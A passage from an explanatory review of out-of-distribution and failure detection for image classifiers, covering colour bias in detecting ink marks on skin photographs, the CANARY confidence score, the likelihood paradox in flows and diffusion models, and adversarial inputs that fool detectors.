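| Extra class for outliers | 0.834 | 0.683 | 0.730 | 0.652 |

The Mahalanobis distance performs better than the MSP on red ink but worse on the other colours.

The paper's headline figure is that the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC is 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. That figure leaves out purple and green ink; with them included, the gap is 13 points. Both figures depend on only 22 photographs that have red ink and no other colour. The researchers also ran a significance test comparing red with green ink across the 25 networks, but every network was tested on the same few photographs, so the test can't show whether another 22 would give the same gap. There are far more charts, 947 in lesion-like colours and 1,186 in others, and for them the Mahalanobis distance's gap is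 only 1.3 points.

Each figure is also a method's best result across all its settings, selected using the test images, which a developer couldn't do. With features from some layers of the network, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

### Changing only the colour

Red and black marks could differ in more than colour, such as size or the kind of photograph they appear in. To rule this out, the researchers recoloured the charts without changing the rest of each photograph. When they turned the lesion-like charts black, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.938. When they gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion, it rose from 0.954 to 0.961. The nearest-neighbour distance fits the pattern less well. Its AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.859 in the first case, as expected, but also fell in the second, from 0.906 to 0.890.

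Another control changed the training images. The heart appears bright in a chest X-ray, and for a classifier of enlarged hearts, the Mahalanobis distance detected small bright squares better than dark ones, by about 6%. After the researchers darkened the heart in every training image and retrained the classifier, dark squares were easier to detect than bright ones, by about 4%. The same squares became easier or harder to detect depending on what the classifier had learned to use, which is stronger evidence than the 22 red marks.

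The industrial tests provide less evidence. For metal nuts, the researchers had eight images with blue ink and eight with black. The two colours are almost equally far from the colour of the metal, and the paper contradicts itself about which one counts as similar.

### Why feature-based scores discount colour

Scores based on features lost 7.1 points on average between similar and dissimilar colours in the skin photographs, compared with 1.5 for scores based on the classifier's output or last hidden layer. Anthony and colleagues trace this to the directions in which the training features vary most. Leaving the separate classes aside, the Mahalanobis score is a sum over directions $v_k$, each divided by the variance $\lambda_k$ of the training features along it:

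$$S(x) = \sum_k \frac{\big(v_k \cdot (h(x)-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A shift of 3 along a direction with variance 9 adds 1 to the score, which is what an ordinary image adds on average along that direction. The same shift along a direction with variance 0.25 adds 36. If ordinary skin photographs vary a lot in colour and brightness, the directions that carry colour have high variance, so an unusual colour adds little to the score.

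To test this, the researchers measured how well each direction separated artefacts in similar colours from those in dissimilar ones. Directions with more variance tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a score that ignored colour would make red and black ink equally easy to detect. Something must also make the features of black ink more ordinary than those of red ink. Perhaps the network has learned to respond strongly to reddish patches, so red ink changes many features and black ink only a few, but the experiments don't test this.

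### Three attempts at a repair

The first repair removes the five directions that best separate the colours. The researchers found these directions using the charts and tested the repair on ink. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.758 on dissimilar ink but hardly changed on red ink (0.770 to 0.775).

However, the repair depends on how many directions are removed. Removing ten instead of five lowered the AUROC to 0.594 on dissimilar ink and 0.537 on red ink. The figures that favour five directions also seem to come from the ink photographs, so the researchers may have chosen that number using the test data. The repair made XOOD-M, one of the five scores reported, worse on both kinds of ink. A developer would also need photographs of artefacts in several colours to find the directions.

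The second repair is colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. Anthony and colleagues judge it unreliable because it often leaves the gap between colours in place. But for the Mahalanobis distance, light jitter raised the AUROC from 0.770 to 0.856 on red ink and from 0.636 to 0.709 on the other colours, and lowered classification accuracy by only 0.1 points. A clinic that wants to catch marks of any colour would probably accept the gap in exchange for these gains. The MSP's AUROC on red ink, however, fell by 6 points.

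Training with outliers did little for the difficult colours. Outlier exposure scored 0.673 on dissimilar ink, slightly below the MSP, which used no outliers. The extra class did well on red ink but no better than the MSP on the rest. This is probably because the outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, from which a network can learn very little about black ink on skin.

Only one of the 40 methods showed no drop on any of the three skin tests. It compares each photograph with a diffusion model's reconstruction and takes 4.8 seconds per image, while the Mahalanobis distance takes 12 milliseconds.

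### Confident mistakes on known classes

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about an unaltered image of a known class. Catching such mistakes is called failure prediction rather than novelty detection. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) study this problem for ImageNet classifiers and propose CANARY, a score that supplements the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

They start from how little of the feature vector the MSP responds to. If $k$ is the top class and $w_j$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $j$, the gradient of the top probability with respect to the features is

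$$\nabla_h\, p_k = p_k\Big(w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j\Big)$$

The gradient of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with respect to the features points in a single direction, which differs from image to image. A small change in the features at right angles to the gradient leaves the MSP unchanged to first order. The features of ViT-B/16, the main network in the study, have 768 dimensions, so 767 independent directions have no first-order effect. Larger changes in those directions can still affect the MSP.

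That count is less serious than it sounds, because any smooth score that reduces 768 numbers to one has a single gradient direction at each point, including the one Shin and Kim propose. It matters more whether another measurement of the features adds information that the MSP lacks, which Shin and Kim determine by experiment.

The comparison covered many ways of measuring how unusual an image's features are, alone and combined with the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved a score by 5.6 points of AUROC when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the MSP, because the MSP already reflects how well an image fits its class. The part of the features that does little to separate the classes still helped when combined with the MSP. CANARY measures that part in four steps.

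1. Take the features of correctly classified training images, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove those directions from every feature vector. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual of 256 dimensions.
2. Measure the distance from the new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and the MSP into percentiles among correctly classified validation images. The results, $s_r$ and $s_m$, are close to 0 for an unusual distance or an unusually low confidence.
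4. Combine them into one confidence score, with a weight $w$ chosen on ordinary validation images:

$$S(x) = w \ln s_m(x) + (1-w) \ln s_r(x)$$

Suppose the food classifier labels two photographs "soup" with the same confidence, $s_m = 0.6$, but $s_r$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.02 for the second. With $w = 0.7$, their scores are −0.57 and −1.53, and the second photograph would go to a person first. With $w = 0.95$, the scores are much closer, at −0.52 and −0.68.

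### What 382 out of 385 means

Shin and Kim tested five networks, each on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, for a total of 385 settings. Their main measure is how many more errors a system accepts than it would with a perfect ranking, averaged over all possible thresholds. CANARY matched or improved on the MSP in 382 settings by this measure and in 379 by AUROC, where it never fell more than 0.0002 below the MSP.

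The improvements were mostly small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 with ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 with EfficientNet-B4, where the MSP was weakest. The largest improvements came on ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions. EfficientNet-B4's AUROC on that dataset rose from 0.813 to 0.841.

The near-perfect record is partly a result of the design. The best weight $w$ was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, so the combined score stays close to the MSP wherever the residual adds little. The settings also overlap considerably, since 375 of the 385 are artificial corruptions, with 15 types at five strengths for each network. But no other method in the comparison was as dependable. The closest one, which also combines the softmax output with a residual, fell up to 0.039 below the MSP.

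The study also found that two novelty scores predicted failures no better than chance on ViT-B/16. Nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.494 for ranking right and wrong answers, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.423.

CANARY can't catch a mistake when the input's features are typical of the wrong class. If a soup produces the features of an ordinary salad, its residual is ordinary too. Novelty detectors also fail when features overlap in this way.

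### Novel images with a higher likelihood

A generative model that has learned the probability density $p(x)$ of familiar images could be used to detect novel ones without a classifier, by flagging images with low density. This method fails when the model assigns novel images a higher density than familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The same reversal appeared in models trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, trained on faces and tested on house numbers, and trained on ImageNet and tested on three other datasets.

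Nalisnick and colleagues focused on normalizing flows, which turn an image into simple random noise through reversible steps, so the image's density under the model can be computed exactly. For a restricted kind of flow, they explained the reversal by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

A Gaussian shows how variance alone can do it. Suppose the familiar images have variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions and the model fits them perfectly. If the novel images have the same mean but a smaller variance $\tau^2$, their average log density is higher than that of the familiar images by

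$$\frac{d}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. If novel images have half the variance of familiar ones, their average log density is 768 higher, while the log density of familiar images has a standard deviation of only about 39. Almost every novel image then has a higher likelihood than every familiar one, and the AUROC is close to 0.

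*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) shows that the problem persists. Glow, a well-known flow, produces the same reversal for house numbers when trained on either CIFAR-10 or faces. The reversal is strongest when the familiar images are more complex than the novel ones.

### Typicality and other repairs

One remedy is to flag a likelihood that is unusually high as well as one that is unusually low. The typicality test measures how far an image's negative log-likelihood lies from its average $H$ over familiar images:

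$$S(x) = \big|-\log p(x) - H\big|$$

In the Gaussian example, the novel images lie about 20 standard deviations from the average, so this test detects them easily. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies it to single images with a diffusion model and reports large gains on house numbers and simple artificial images.

The test misses any novel image whose likelihood is average. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also objects that there are many ways to define "typical". For example, under a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ large, nearly all samples have a length close to $\sqrt{d}$. The vector of all zeros is therefore highly atypical in length, but it is perfectly typical in the average of its entries.

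Li and colleagues, who wrote that paper, object more fundamentally to using density at all. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is novel depends on $p(x \mid \text{novel})/p(x)$, and the density $p(x)$ is only the denominator. In their example, familiar points come from a Gaussian centred at 0 and novel points from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred at 0 describes the familiar data perfectly, but its density gives an AUROC of only 0.855 because it also flags familiar points far to the left. Moving the model's centre far to the left raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible, even though the model then describes the familiar data very poorly.

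The probability a model assigns to an input also depends on how the model divides up the familiar data. If dogs and cats are equally common but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to 10, a model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than it gives a typical cat. This difference doesn't indicate whether either animal is novel.

Li and colleagues found the same tension between accuracy and detection in real models. As they simplified the covariance of a Gaussian model of ImageNet features, the model became less accurate but steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet did very badly at detecting photographs of textures but reasonably well at detecting the plants and animals of iNaturalist. It had never trained on textures, but it could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately, so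 its error on them stayed low.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, February 2026) adds a second source of information to the flow, a stored set of familiar images. The method compares each input with this set and perturbs the input more strongly the less it resembles the stored images. This lowers the likelihood of novel images relative to familiar ones, which restores the expected order without retraining the flow. The order stays correct even when the flow receives only noise instead of the image, so the information about novelty must then come from the comparison with the stored images. The method may work well as a detector, but it is not evidence that the flow's density can be used to distinguish novel images from familiar ones.

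### Inputs altered to escape detection

The inputs above fooled detectors without being designed to, but an attacker can fool one deliberately by slightly changing every pixel in whichever direction raises the classifier's confidence. Simple arithmetic shows why this is so effective.

Suppose the food classifier makes a uniform prediction for a selfie of 32 by 32 pixels, and raising any one of its 3,072 colour values by $\delta$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) changes the gap between the pizza logit and the others by $0.05\,\delta$, upwards for some values and downwards for others. Changing each value by 8/255, which is hard to notice, can then move the gap by

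$$3072 \times 0.05 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

The pizza probability rises from 25% to about 98%. Random noise of the same size would typically move the gap by only 0.09, because most of the changes cancel out, so a detector can tolerate noise and still fail against a deliberate change. The calculation treats the network as linear over a small range, which is only roughly true.

The same method works against any score with a usable gradient, including the energy and the Mahalanobis distance. It also causes false alarms by making the classifier unsure about a real pizza.

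In Hein and colleagues' experiments with noise images, adversarial changes to the images lowered the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) almost to zero. Adversarial training on noise altered in the same way made detection nearly perfect.

That recovery is impressive but narrow, because noise is much easier to tell from photographs than a new kind of object is, and the training covers only changes no larger than those it used. DivOE applies a similar search to real outliers, so it might make a detector harder to fool, though its purpose is better detection of ordinary novel images. Shin and Kim leave adversarial inputs to future work, so it is unknown how well CANARY would handle them. An attacker who knew the residual score could try to lower it and raise the MSP at the same time.

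### Where more outliers would help

Training on outliers is the wrong way to correct a classifier's confident mistakes on shifted images of known classes. Labelled examples of the shift would be more useful. A blurred photograph of soup, for example, still has a correct label, which the classifier could learn instead of being trained to be unsure. Li and colleagues' classifier lost accuracy on shifted images after outlier exposure, which shows the danger.

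When an attacker deliberately alters inputs, the number of training outliers matters less than the search around each one. Plain noise gave the classifier as many examples as it could use but didn't protect it. SEE-OoD's search wouldn't supply the examples the classifier lacked, because its generator moves towards inputs with uncertain predictions, while an attacker moves towards inputs with confident ones.

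Ink is a more promising case. The CIFAR-10 outliers failed because they had nothing to do with marks on skin, and suitable ones would be easy to make by adding marks to the training photographs. The marks would have to be in many colours. If every collected outlier had red ink, a search guided by the classifier's scores might mostly produce more reddish marks, since those affect the scores. Anthony and colleagues did not test outliers with added marks.

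For generative models, outliers can supply the missing numerator, $p(x \mid \text{novel})$. In the example with familiar points around 0 and novel points around 2, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is $2x - 2$. Using it as the score raises the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.921 without distorting the model of the familiar data. But on a second kind of novel input, centred at −2, the ratio learned from the first kind has an AUROC of only 0.079, because points far to the left get the lowest novelty scores. The density of the familiar data alone would detect this second kind with an AUROC of 0.855, as it did the first.
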